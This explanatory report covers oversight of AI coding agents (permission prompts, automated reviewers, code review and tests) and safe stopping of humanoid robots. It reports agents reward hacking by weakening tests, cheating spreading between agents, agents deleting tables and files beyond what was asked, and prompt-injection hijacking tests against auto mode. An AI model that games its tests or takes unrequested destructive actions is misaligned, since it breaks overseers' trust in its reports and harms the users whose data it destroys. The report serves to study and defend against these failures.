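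One case is close to the production database example. A user asked an agent to run a migration, which changes how a database is organised, but the command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it. The new reviewer blocked it because the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the agent then made a backup and ran only the migration. The method cannot undo effects outside the isolated copy, so a team with a live database would have to try the command on a duplicate first.

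### Anthropic's August 2026 study

In the largest comparison between people and an automated reviewer, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while the automated reviewer, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0 per cent).

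Anthropic also gives the number that only one side caught, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Testers blocked | Testers approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or auto mode could block a command, together they would stop 943, or 89.6 per cent, only 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone. Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed (5 per cent), compared with 15 per cent of those it caught. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

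Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when the command appeared, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The study has other limits. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it broke. Each saw only one planted command, so the study could not show whether people become more careful after a scare. The commands were clearly dangerous, which made them easier for the reviewer to judge than the vague requests in AmPermBench. Anthropic was also testing its own product, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the study.

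Anthropic commissioned some outside tests of auto mode. The safety company Apollo Research attacked it with synthetic examples, and the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened auto mode. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through planted instructions succeeded with auto mode on. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so the zero success rate is probably due mostly to the models themselves. The software developer Willison (2026) welcomed the hijacking result but wanted more independent confirmation.

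Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the experiment. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode.

Flagged sessions are not a random sample, however. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 10 of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, even though the two modes were equally safe. A similar gap could arise if auto mode sessions ran longer and gave the safety systems more minor things to flag. Users also chose their own mode, and may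 have kept manual approval for riskier work. The data cover only accounts that had agreed to share them.

### Why people did better in other experiments

People caught far more harmful actions in two smaller studies, the experiment by Hossain and colleagues and *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In Yan's study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and payments. The table shows the groups that answered an ordinary prompt for every action.

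| | Anthropic | Hossain and colleagues | Yan |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,053 paid testers | 20 volunteers | 34 paid participants |
| Harmful or unrequested actions | 1 per session | 6 of 12 | 7 of 18 |
| Content of the prompt | A command | A short description | A description in plain language |
| Share blocked | 13.6% | 45% | 59.6% |

The comparison is imperfect because the participants and the harms differed. But people who see a bad request every few minutes have more reason to stay alert than someone who has just approved 60 harmless commands. In that respect, Anthropic's set-up is closer to everyday coding.

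Yan mainly tested whether people protect themselves better by writing rules in advance. One group had to approve or block every action. In a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the user. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The rule-writers blocked about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6 per cent in the first group and 53.9 per cent in the second. The difference between the rule-writers and the second group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

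The rules failed mostly because they postponed decisions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the assistant asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, participants had approved 133 when asked. A "never" rule on private information would have blocked two unrequested actions and no necessary ones, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. Participants did not know what would come up that day, so it was reasonable for them not to rule actions out in advance.

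In the second group, Yan's model picked out all seven unrequested actions and referred them to the participants, who approved 46 per cent of them. If it had blocked everything it referred, it would have stopped all seven, along with three actions that the task required. The effectiveness of an automated reviewer that refers actions to a person therefore depends on that person's decisions. Yan's participants were not programmers and nothing real was at stake, so developers who write rules for their own systems may do better.

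### Why users reject plans but approve actions

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see but only 3 per cent of single actions, according to Anthropic. Much of the gap is probably because most single actions are fine, while plans give people more to disagree with. For example, a developer may reject a plan because it uses the wrong software library, which has nothing to do with safety. But these reasons can't explain why testers approved 86 per cent of clearly dangerous commands.

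Fatigue may also be part of the reason, since a user may see one plan and then a hundred prompts. It can't be the whole reason, because testers missed about 83 per cent of dangerous commands even early in a session.

A third explanation is that plans are easier to judge. Hossain and colleagues kept the number of decisions at 12, and people still approved far fewer harmful requests when the prompt showed the original instruction and the likely consequence. A plan gives people some of the same information. Rejecting a plan also wastes little, because no work has started. But people who ask for plans may be more careful than those who don't, and that possibility is consistent with Anthropic's figures.

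People may reject many plans without catching the dangerous ones, and none of these studies tested this by planting a dangerous step in a plan. The evidence still supports asking people about the plan as well as any irreversible step, because they seem to engage with plans. The plan could also supply the scope that automated reviewers lack. If it names the environment, the owner and the component that the agent may change, the reviewer can check each later command against the plan the user approved.

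### How many prompts a person can handle

Extra approval requests can make a system less safe if they exhaust the reviewer's attention. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of requests. After that, the reviewer's reliability falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20 per cent. When the reviewer had a capacity of 25 requests and was sent all 125 actions in the test, 57 per cent of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42 per cent when the reviewer was sent only 64 per cent of all actions.

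An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious command among harmless ones. In the simulation, under a policy that referred most routine actions to the person, the malicious command was approved 40 per cent of the time after 50 harmless ones. Under a policy that referred about a quarter of them, approval reached that rate only after around 100 harmless commands.

These results follow from the fatigue that Turan assumed, and no people took part. The assumptions seem generous, because Anthropic's testers started at about 17 per cent, below the level that Turan gives a completely exhausted reviewer. The testers' decline to 5 per cent does support the general idea. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) also supports it. It found that the approval rate for agents' finished code rose from 28 to 42 per cent as reviewers gained experience, though the code may also have improved.

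### Deciding which actions still need a person

A team can keep the number of prompts small by dealing with most actions in other ways first:

1. **Remove access the task doesn't need.** If the agent has no production password and no way to find one, nobody has to judge its production commands.
2. **Write down the scope.** It should name the environment, the data and the components that the agent may change. It belongs in a settings file that the reviewer always receives, because Zhong and colleagues found 28 reports in which a long session had pushed the user's instructions out of the agent's working memory.
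3. **Let harmless and easily reversed actions through.** These include reading ordinary project files and editing code under version control, which someone can inspect before release.
4. **Send the rest to an automated reviewer.** Where possible, run the command on a copy first, so that the reviewer can judge its effects.
5. **Ask a person about what remains.** That means actions that nobody can undo, changes to production or shared systems, requests for extra privileges, and anything for which the scope is unclear.

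For borderline groups of actions, a team can use the gate-value formula to judge whether review is worth a person's time, as long as it assumes a realistic catch rate. The 80 per cent in the earlier example would be very optimistic for a tired developer.

The few remaining prompts should give the target, the number of records, the original instruction, and the likely effect. A good one might read: "Delete 4,212 customer records from production? Your instruction was to remove old test accounts. On last night's copy, 3,980 of these accounts had logged in this month. Restoring them would take 40 minutes." An engineer can answer that without knowing how the command works. An engineer who says no should also be able to forbid the agent from deleting those records by any other method.

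Anthropic similarly recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even with auto mode on. Its testers caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, but that rate may not apply to these reviews. The testers were answering a stream of routine prompts about somebody else's project, and none of these studies tested an experienced engineer who sees one well-explained production command a day.

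The benefit of adding that engineer could be large or negligible. If auto mode misses 11 per cent of dangerous commands and the engineer catches three-quarters of those, only about 3 per cent get through. If the engineer does no better than Anthropic's testers did on the same misses, more than 10 per cent get through. A company that doesn't know which estimate is closer should keep the automated reviewer on for production commands as well.

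## Testing and reviewing the code an agent delivers

An agent's code, unlike a live command, does nothing until someone deploys it, so most of the oversight can wait until the agent has finished.

Software suits this kind of oversight unusually well. Developers can keep a change on a branch, a separate copy of the project where it cannot affect customers. They can run hundreds of tests on it in minutes and compare it with the old version line by line, in a display called a diff. The change usually arrives as a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main code, which other people can comment on before somebody accepts it. Developers can then release the change to a few customers and go back to the previous version if something breaks.

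### One change, from the agent to the customers

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to add a way for customers to update their phone numbers on its website. The agent writes 60 lines of code and opens a pull request.

Automated tests usually come first. Each test runs part of the program with a set input and compares the result with the expected one. The tests would catch a page that crashes when the phone number is blank, provided someone had written a test for that. They would also show whether the change had broken the login page. But if the tests use only British numbers, they will pass even when the page rejects French ones.

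A person then reads the diff. The reviewer might notice that the code never checks whose number it is changing, so any customer who logs in could alter someone else's. The reviewer can also object that the feature is not what the company asked for, or that the next developer will struggle to maintain it. It is harder to tell from the diff how the code will perform on real data. The page may search the whole customer database each time it loads, which takes no noticeable time with the 50 records on a test machine but eight seconds with four million.

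A staged release can expose that problem. The company turns on the new page for 1 per cent of customers, watches the error rate and loading times, and then raises the share. Rare faults need a larger first group. If a fault affects a share f of customers, and n customers use the new page, then:

**chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ**

If a fault affects one customer in 1,000, a release to 500 customers has only a 39 per cent chance of producing a failure, while a release to 5,000 has a 99 per cent chance. Someone also has to recognise the failure. A slow page shows up on a graph, but a customer may not find out for months that a stranger has changed their phone number.

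Rollback restores the previous version of the code, often within minutes, but it does not restore data that the faulty version overwrote, such as phone numbers. If the change also reorganised the database, the old code may not work with the new structure. Careful teams therefore add the new structure first and delete the old one weeks later, in a separate change.

### Actions that break the pattern

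These checks don't work for actions that take effect before the review or that a rollback cannot reverse, such as deleting data without a backup, making a payment or emailing a customer. Those actions still need a permission prompt or another gate. So does publishing a secret, which is easier to overlook. If an agent puts a database password in a public repository, deleting the file afterwards does little, because the password stays in the project's history and strangers may already have copied it. The company has to cancel the password, issue a new one and find out whether anyone used it.

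Testing can do damage too, because it involves running the code. Many tests begin by emptying a database table, and if the test machine has the production password, that could be the real customer table. Test machines should therefore have no access to production.

Most of the misbehaviour users report is recoverable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports about AI agents. A language model sorted them by type and severity, rating 79 per cent as causing no real damage or a recoverable loss, 17 per cent as costly to recover from and 3.4 per cent as irreversible or critical. About one in six reports involved a destructive action. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are probably more likely to post about a lost database than about a bug they fixed quickly.

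### How developers oversee their agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents for work at least once a week, and 13 had been programming for seven years or more. Twelve worked at Microsoft, like the researchers. The interviewer asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's work, and the researchers grouped the answers into four forms of oversight.

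| Form of oversight | What the developers did | What they found difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits in advance | Wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, ruled out certain code libraries | Agents sometimes ignored instructions, and developers knew little about how the agents worked or where their data went |
| Planning together | Drafted a plan with the agent, split the task into small pieces, wrote the crucial lines themselves | Judging how much detail an agent needs, and spelling out what a colleague would find obvious |
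| Monitoring live | Glanced at logs, stopped agents that ran for suspiciously long | The agent's stated reasons could be wrong, and correcting it midway often failed, so they had to start again |
| Reviewing afterwards | Read the diff, ran tests, asked another model to check | They understood the code less well because they had not written it, and had to reread it after every fix |

The developers talked most about reviewing agents' work afterwards and rarely monitored it live. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly. Live monitoring may matter more for agents that work for hours, although it would also be more tedious.

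How strictly the developers reviewed an agent's code depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues on connected systems relied on that developer to know exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Salerno and colleagues similarly found a year later that scrutiny depended on trust, the importance of the task and time pressure.

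Dhanorkar and colleagues also describe four shortcuts that developers take when reviewing. They treat the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it did, take passing tests as proof that the code is correct, and skim for anything that looks odd. They also trust the agent on subjects they don't know well, where they are least able to spot a mistake. One developer read every line of a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, decided that the lines "looked legit", and released it.

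Relying on test results may be the most harmful shortcut a reviewer can take, because it turns two checks into one. Suppose that tests stop 80 of 100 faulty changes, and a reviewer who reads the code would catch half of the other 20. Ten faulty changes get through if the reviewer reads the code, and all 20 get through if the reviewer approves anything that passes the tests.

Dhanorkar and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to agents producing more code than people can read closely, rather than to laziness. They expect developers to take some shortcuts and want more debate about which ones are acceptable. The interviews cannot show how often the shortcuts let faults through. The participants were also experienced developers at mostly well-funded companies, and less experienced developers may find reviewing harder.

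### How much review the code gets

Public records from GitHub, a website where developers share code, suggest that people often accept AI-assisted changes with no visible discussion. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests that people wrote with and without an AI agent, in the same projects over the same period. In the table, newcomers are people who had written none of the project's existing code.

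| | Written with an agent | Written without one |
|---|---|---|
| Merged changes | 19,263 | 140,042 |
| Merged with no comment or review from another person | 79.0% | 19.8% |
| Reviews per merged change, newcomers | 0.15 | 5.52 |
| Average time to merge, newcomers | 0.18 days (about 4 hours) | 3.68 days |

Newcomers' changes normally get the most discussion, which makes sense because reviewers don't yet know their work, but newcomers' AI-assisted changes got the least. Gao and colleagues suspect that people use agents for easier jobs, such as small fixes that need little discussion, but they did not compare the types of task.

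The method of counting reviews may also explain part of the gap. A developer who carefully checks an agent's code before submitting it leaves no record, because the submitter's comments do not count. When agents submitted changes under their own accounts, only 1.7 per cent of the merged changes had no human comment or review, possibly because the person who had set the task was counted as a reviewer.

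AI agents now do much of the reviewing as well. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71 per cent of agent-written pull requests had a recorded review. Of those, 58 per cent had only AI reviewers, 34 per cent had both AI and human reviewers, and 8 per cent had only human ones. A person left a recorded review on about 30 per cent of all agent-written pull requests, and about a quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent. An AI reviewer can find real bugs, but one that runs on the same model as the agent may misread the request in the same way.

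When people do review AI-written code, it seems to take them longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' results, because the analysis leaves out changes that nobody discussed.

### What reviewers look at

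A reviewer who spends longer on AI-written code does not necessarily read it more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool. They rotated the labels so that the same passage was labelled for some participants and not for others.

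Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by about 5 seconds for one six-line passage and 15 seconds, or 60 per cent, for a more complex one of 25 lines. But their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length whether or not the code was labelled. Shorter jumps would have suggested closer reading, so the label apparently made people slower but not more thorough, although several believed they had been more thorough.

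The files contained deliberate faults, but Khojah and colleagues did not measure how many the participants found. The extra time may still have helped, since in earlier research they cite, people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. A company that wants to know its own reviewers' catch rate would have to seed code with known faults.

The labels also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review, some of them to check whether the code matched the prompt. This is a good reason to attach the original request to every agent-written pull request, because a reviewer who sees only the code can judge whether it works but can't tell whether it does what the requester wanted.

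### Code that passes its tests but fails review

Passing tests is weaker evidence of good code than many developers assume. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, examined AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark based on real faults and requests in open-source projects. An automated grader runs tests to mark each solution. METR asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 of these solutions from three projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

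The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 per cent of them. METR used that figure as its baseline, so a model whose solutions won approval 34 per cent of the time would score 50 per cent. On this adjusted measure, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed the tests.

Maintainers rejected some solutions because they failed to fix the problem or broke other parts of the project, but rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so the rejected half of the code was not all faulty. The 68 per cent baseline also shows how much reviewers disagree, because they turned down about a third of the code that their own projects had once accepted.

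The agents had one attempt each and could not respond to comments, whereas a human developer normally would. METR expects that better prompting and feedback would fix many of the problems. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better. However, the maintainers did not penalise solutions for lacking their own tests, which made the review easier to pass.

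Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers often write tests to check one particular solution, so the tests can fail a different solution that works equally well. METR found only one such case among 27 problems, but these came from a benchmark that people had already screened for unfair tests. An ordinary company's tests probably haven't been screened this way, so someone should check whether a failed test is fair before telling the agent to try again.

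### Keeping the tests out of the agent's control

Tests are even less reliable if the agent can change them. An agent that has to make a failing test pass can fix the code or weaken the test, and the test will pass either way. Weakening the test is a form of reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models covered, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, the highest rate.

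Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than interference with tests. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent meant to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using. The rates are therefore more useful for choosing a model than for predicting how often it will tamper with a particular company's tests. Even at the lowest rate, a company that ran 1,000 similar tasks a week would have eight incidents a week, so using a better model does not justify giving the agent control of its tests.

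Cheating can also spread between agents that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents cheated. A team that runs several agents should therefore remove rejected cheats from any record that the other agents can read.

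Agents can write useful tests, but a person should write or approve the ones that decide whether a change is acceptable, ideally before the agent starts. Those tests should be stored where the agent cannot edit them and run on a machine whose settings it cannot change. Keeping some of them hidden makes it harder for the agent to write code that works only for the tested cases.

Sometimes a test has to change, for example because the company now accepts foreign phone numbers. The agent can propose the change in a separate pull request, so that a reviewer doesn't miss it among hundreds of lines of other code. When the agent fixes a bug and adds a test for the fix, the team can also run that test on the old code. If it passes there too, it does not test the fix.

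One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed thought people could stop reading agents' code if they took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the designer wanted. METR's results suggest that few projects have tests that thorough.

### A checklist for reviewed changes

A green tick and an approval in the pull request do not show that anyone has properly reviewed the change. Before treating it as reviewed, a team should be able to answer these questions:

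- **Who read it?** A named person should have read the whole diff, including anything the agent changed after the first round of comments.
- **Does that person understand it?** They should be able to explain what the code does without relying on the agent's summary. If they don't know the programming language or the system, someone who does should read it too.
- **Does it do what the request asked?** The reviewer should compare the code with the original request as well as the agent's plan.
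- **Who controlled the tests?** If the agent edited, skipped or deleted any, a person should have approved that separately.
- **What did the tests leave out?** The reviewer should name at least the main gaps, such as unusual inputs, dishonest users or large amounts of data.
- **Does it contain or expose any secrets?** The team should check for passwords and private data before the code leaves its own machines.
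- **What would a rollback leave behind?** Deleted records, sent emails and changes to the database's structure need their own approval and, where possible, a tested backup.
- **Who is watching the release?** The team should know how many customers will get the change first, which figures would make it stop, and who can roll the change back at that hour.

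## Stopping a robot safely

A robot's movements take effect immediately, unlike unmerged code, so people nearby depend on controls that can interrupt the robot. These controls are simple to build for an arm bolted to the floor but much harder for a robot that balances on two legs.

### Emergency stops and protective stops

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button, and may not reach the button in time. A protective stop is automatic and begins when a sensor detects somebody entering the robot's area. The robot maker ABB's *Safety manual for robot* describes the emergency stop as a complementary measure and warns against using it as a substitute for safeguards. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, advises against using complementary measures as the main protection against any risk that starts out as medium or higher.

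The current international standard for industrial robots (ISO, 2025) covers emergency, protective and normal stops separately. It also includes a mandatory annex on measuring a robot's stopping time and stopping distance.

Engineers sort both kinds of stop into three categories according to what happens to the power, as the arm manufacturer Universal Robots explains in its *Glossary* and *Stop Categories*. The last column applies the categories to a humanoid.

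| Stop category | What happens to the power | Fixed arm | Walking humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off at once | Every joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path | Falls |
| 1 | It stays on until the robot has stopped, then goes off | Stops on its programmed path, then loses power | Stops upright, then falls unless something holds it up |
| 2 | It stays on after the robot has stopped | Holds still under power | Stands for as long as its balance control works |

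A category 0 stop is very dependable for a fixed arm because it doesn't rely on the arm's software. Cutting the power stops the arm even if the program has crashed or is sending it to the wrong place, and the arm will not start any new action. This is not perfectly safe, since the arm may stop with somebody's hand trapped under it, and the ISO standard has a section on moving a robot without drive power.

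A Category 2 stop allows a quicker restart. In one version, which OSHA calls a monitored standstill, the robot keeps its power while sensors monitor the area, and any movement there triggers an immediate stop similar to an emergency stop. Unlike a fixed arm, a humanoid cannot fall back on a power cut if the standstill fails. It also has to keep making small movements to stay upright.

### Why a humanoid falls

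A fixed arm's base can push and pull on the floor, so the arm can freeze in almost any position without tipping over. A humanoid's feet can only push, so it can stand still without falling only while its weight stays over the area beneath and between its feet. During a step, its weight moves beyond that area and the next footfall catches it. If every joint locked mid-step, the robot would topple.

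A humanoid robot stays upright by constantly calculating corrections to its balance. China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect in April 2027, require a robot to update its information about its own body at least 200 times a second, according to the newspaper 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). Cutting the power stops these corrections, so the robot can fall.

Agility Robotics met this problem with its humanoid, Digit. An earlier version had an external safety controller and fell over if it lost communication with it, according to Agility's *Built for the Real World*. The company then put a dedicated safety computer inside the robot and added a Category 1 stop. It didn't consider these changes enough to protect people nearby, and every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers. Agility says its next model will work near people without barriers.

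### The minimum-risk condition

A humanoid robot cannot simply switch off, so its designers have to choose a state for it to reach instead. Engineers call this a minimum-risk condition, a stable state in which the remaining risk is limited and acceptable. The term comes from road vehicles, where it might mean a car parked at the roadside.

A humanoid robot usually stops by standing still with both feet on the floor. *Knowing Their Limits*, from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, describes a robot that first moves to a neutral standing position. People can then attach it to a support harness and safely turn off the power. Standing unsupported is not a fully safe state, because the robot would do harm if its battery ran out or its software crashed, so it is safe to leave only once it is in the harness.

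Moving to the neutral position can be dangerous. The robot may be holding something heavy or standing on a slippery floor, or a person may be in the way of its arm. The same stopping routine may therefore be safe in an empty aisle but harmful beside a conveyor belt.

### The Siemens cell

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, tried to establish how much of a humanoid's stop can be certified with existing methods. The four researchers, all at Siemens, built a work cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres around a Unitree G1, a commercially available robot a little over four feet tall. The robot picked up a one-inch cube, carried it along a conveyor and put it down. The conveyor enclosed most of the cell, and a light curtain, a row of invisible beams, guarded the open side.

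Suppose a worker walks through the curtain while the robot is carrying the cube. The stop then has three parts:

1. **Detection.** The worker interrupts a beam, and an input module passes the signal on. An emergency stop button feeds into the same module.
2. **Evaluation.** A safety controller, an industrial computer that checks itself for faults, decides that the robot must stop and sends the command by radio.
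3. **Reaction.** Software on the robot's own computer receives the command and tells the balancing controller to bring the robot to a standstill.

The robot stays stopped until an operator clears the area and confirms a restart. The radio link also has a watchdog, a timer that stops the robot if valid messages stop arriving. A robot that loses its connection should therefore stand still, unlike the early Digit.

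### What engineers can certify

Safety engineers rate equipment by its expected number of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that would stop the protection from working. They calculate this rate from component failure data, the number of backup channels and the share of faults the system detects by itself. The rate helps determine the equipment's performance level, from a to e (highest), or its safety integrity level (SIL), which goes up to SIL 3 for machinery.

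For comparison, Ding and colleagues used a published Siemens design for an emergency stop on conventional machinery. The design has two contactors, which are heavy-duty electrical switches. Either can cut the power, and the system checks that both work.

| Part of the stop | Conventional machine, dangerous failures per hour | Humanoid cell |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.91 × 10⁻⁹ | Established methods apply, but nobody has yet calculated the figure |
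| Evaluation | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | Established methods apply, but nobody has yet calculated the figure |
| Reaction | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | No established figure |
| Whole stop | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | No established figure |

The contactors' rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ equals one dangerous failure in about 79,000 years of continuous use. In the humanoid cell, a radio receiver, an ordinary computer and the manufacturer's balancing software take the place of the contactors. Nobody has established how often that combination fails or how many of its faults it would detect. Without those figures, the cell has no overall rating, however good the rest of the equipment is.

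Machinery standards are based on the assumption that a machine becomes safe when it loses power, but a balancing robot is safe only while its control system keeps working. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap. They narrowed it by running a standard type of industrial control software on the robot, so that the stop command arrives in a form safety engineers know how to assess. The gap remains because the computer running that software is not safety-rated and the software still has to hand over to the balancing controller.

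Ding and colleagues describe the certifiable outer equipment as capable of performance level e, but they list a deTec2 Core light curtain, which its manufacturer, SICK, rates only for level c, or SIL 1. A factory that needed level e would have to fit a better curtain, such as one of the Type 4 models in SICK's *deTec* (2026). That change is easy, but no equivalent replacement exists for the balancing software.

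### Cutting the connection

Ding and colleagues tested what happens when the robot loses contact with the safety controller. They broke the connection in four ways, three times each: turning off the radio access point, disconnecting an antenna, unplugging the wired link and stopping the safety controller's processor. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

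This is encouraging, but 12 trials can't show that a failure is rare. If the robot fell in 20 per cent of such stops, there would still be about a 7 per cent chance of no falls in 12. It would take about 300 trials without a fall to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1 per cent, and no practical number of trials could demonstrate a rate as low as the contactors'.

The four methods also covered only part of the problem. Each broke the link or stopped the outside controller, but none interfered with the robot's own computer, sensors or balancing software, whose failure rates are unknown.

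How quickly the robot can stop also depends on where it is in its step. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but with one foot in the air, it generally has to finish the step first. Braking too hard can push it over. Ding and colleagues do not break down their results by where the robot was in its step when the connection failed.

Their plan included people interrupting the curtain while the robot walked, picked up the cube and put it down, as well as emergency stops during walking and handling. They report the delays in the system but leave several results to a later study:

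- how far the robot travels before stopping at different speeds
- how often the system stops for no good reason
- how well it copes with repeated stops and restarts
- how much radio interference it tolerates before the watchdog stops the robot

They also leave open which stop category the cell uses. They tentatively compare its stop to Category 1, because the stop is controlled and the power stays on while the robot is stopping. But Category 1 ends with the power going off, and this robot needs power to keep standing. Unless somebody supports the robot and switches it off, Category 2 seems the closer match.

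### How far away the curtain has to be

A light curtain protects people only if the robot stops before they can reach it. This is the timing condition from earlier in another form, with the time to harm replaced by the distance a person has to walk. Ding and colleagues give the standard formula:

**S = K × T + C**

S is the minimum distance between the curtain and the danger, K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the total time from when the beam is interrupted to when the robot stops. C allows for how far someone could reach through the curtain before it detects them.

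The standard sets K at 1,600 millimetres per second for walking and 2,000 for a reaching hand. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains that designers may use 1,600 for a hand if 2,000 gives a distance of more than half a metre, as it does here. C is zero for a curtain that can detect objects as small as 14 millimetres.

Ding and colleagues give the delays but no distance in metres. The distances below are calculated from their longest delays, with C set to zero.

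| Step | With measured radio delay | With watchdog limit |
|---|---|---|
| Curtain detects the person | 11 ms | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Safety controller responds | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| Command travels by radio | 39 ms | 192 ms |
| Robot receives the command | 20 ms | 20 ms |
| Robot comes to a standstill | 1,000 ms | 1,000 ms |
| **Total time, T** | **1.12 s** | **1.27 s** |
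| **Distance, S** | **1.8 m** | **2.0 m** |

The watchdog column is safer to design for, because a radio delay can last as long as the watchdog limit before the system treats the connection as lost. Even that column may be slightly optimistic, since the watchdog limit and the longest standstill time add up to 1.19 seconds, but the slowest of the 12 trials took 1.3 seconds. An extra tenth of a second adds 16 centimetres of travel.

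If the curtain runs along one of the cell's long sides, the cell is only 1.5 metres deep, so a person could walk through the curtain and reach the robot anywhere in the cell before it stopped moving. To let the robot use the whole cell, the factory would have to put the curtain about two metres outside the cell and block any way of stepping in behind the beams. If the curtain runs along a short side, the cell is 3 metres deep and the robot could work in the farthest metre.

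Faster electronics would barely shorten the distance. The curtain, input module, safety controller and radio together account for 0.10 of the 1.12 seconds, or 16 centimetres of the distance. Nearly all the rest is the robot's stopping time, which ranged from 0.3 to 1.0 seconds. So even the position of the curtain depends on the uncertified balancing software.

These distances also assume that the robot stays where it is. If a humanoid walks towards the person, the gap closes at their combined speed. The Chinese standards advise a maximum of 0.5 metres per second near people. At that speed, the distance rises to about 2.4 metres with the measured radio delay and 2.7 metres with the watchdog limit. These figures are deliberately cautious because they assume the robot moves at full speed until it stops. If it slowed evenly during the last second, the 2.4-metre figure would fall to about 2.1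 metres. Ding and colleagues address this risk by limiting the robot's speed and where it can walk.

A curtain that detects only objects of 30 millimetres or more also adds to the distance, because C is then 8 × (30 − 14), or 128 millimetres. The 2024 edition of the standard replaces C with two allowances, and BSI's *BS EN ISO 13855* (2024) lists a new calculation for mobile machines that people might approach from any direction. A designer should therefore use the current edition, although the simple formula shows the scale of the problem.

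These distances don't protect anyone from a falling robot. ISO (2024) excludes gravity falls from its scope. A G1 that topples could hit somebody more than a metre from its feet, including somebody outside the curtain if the robot was working close to the curtain. The factory has to allow for that separately, for example with a solid barrier.

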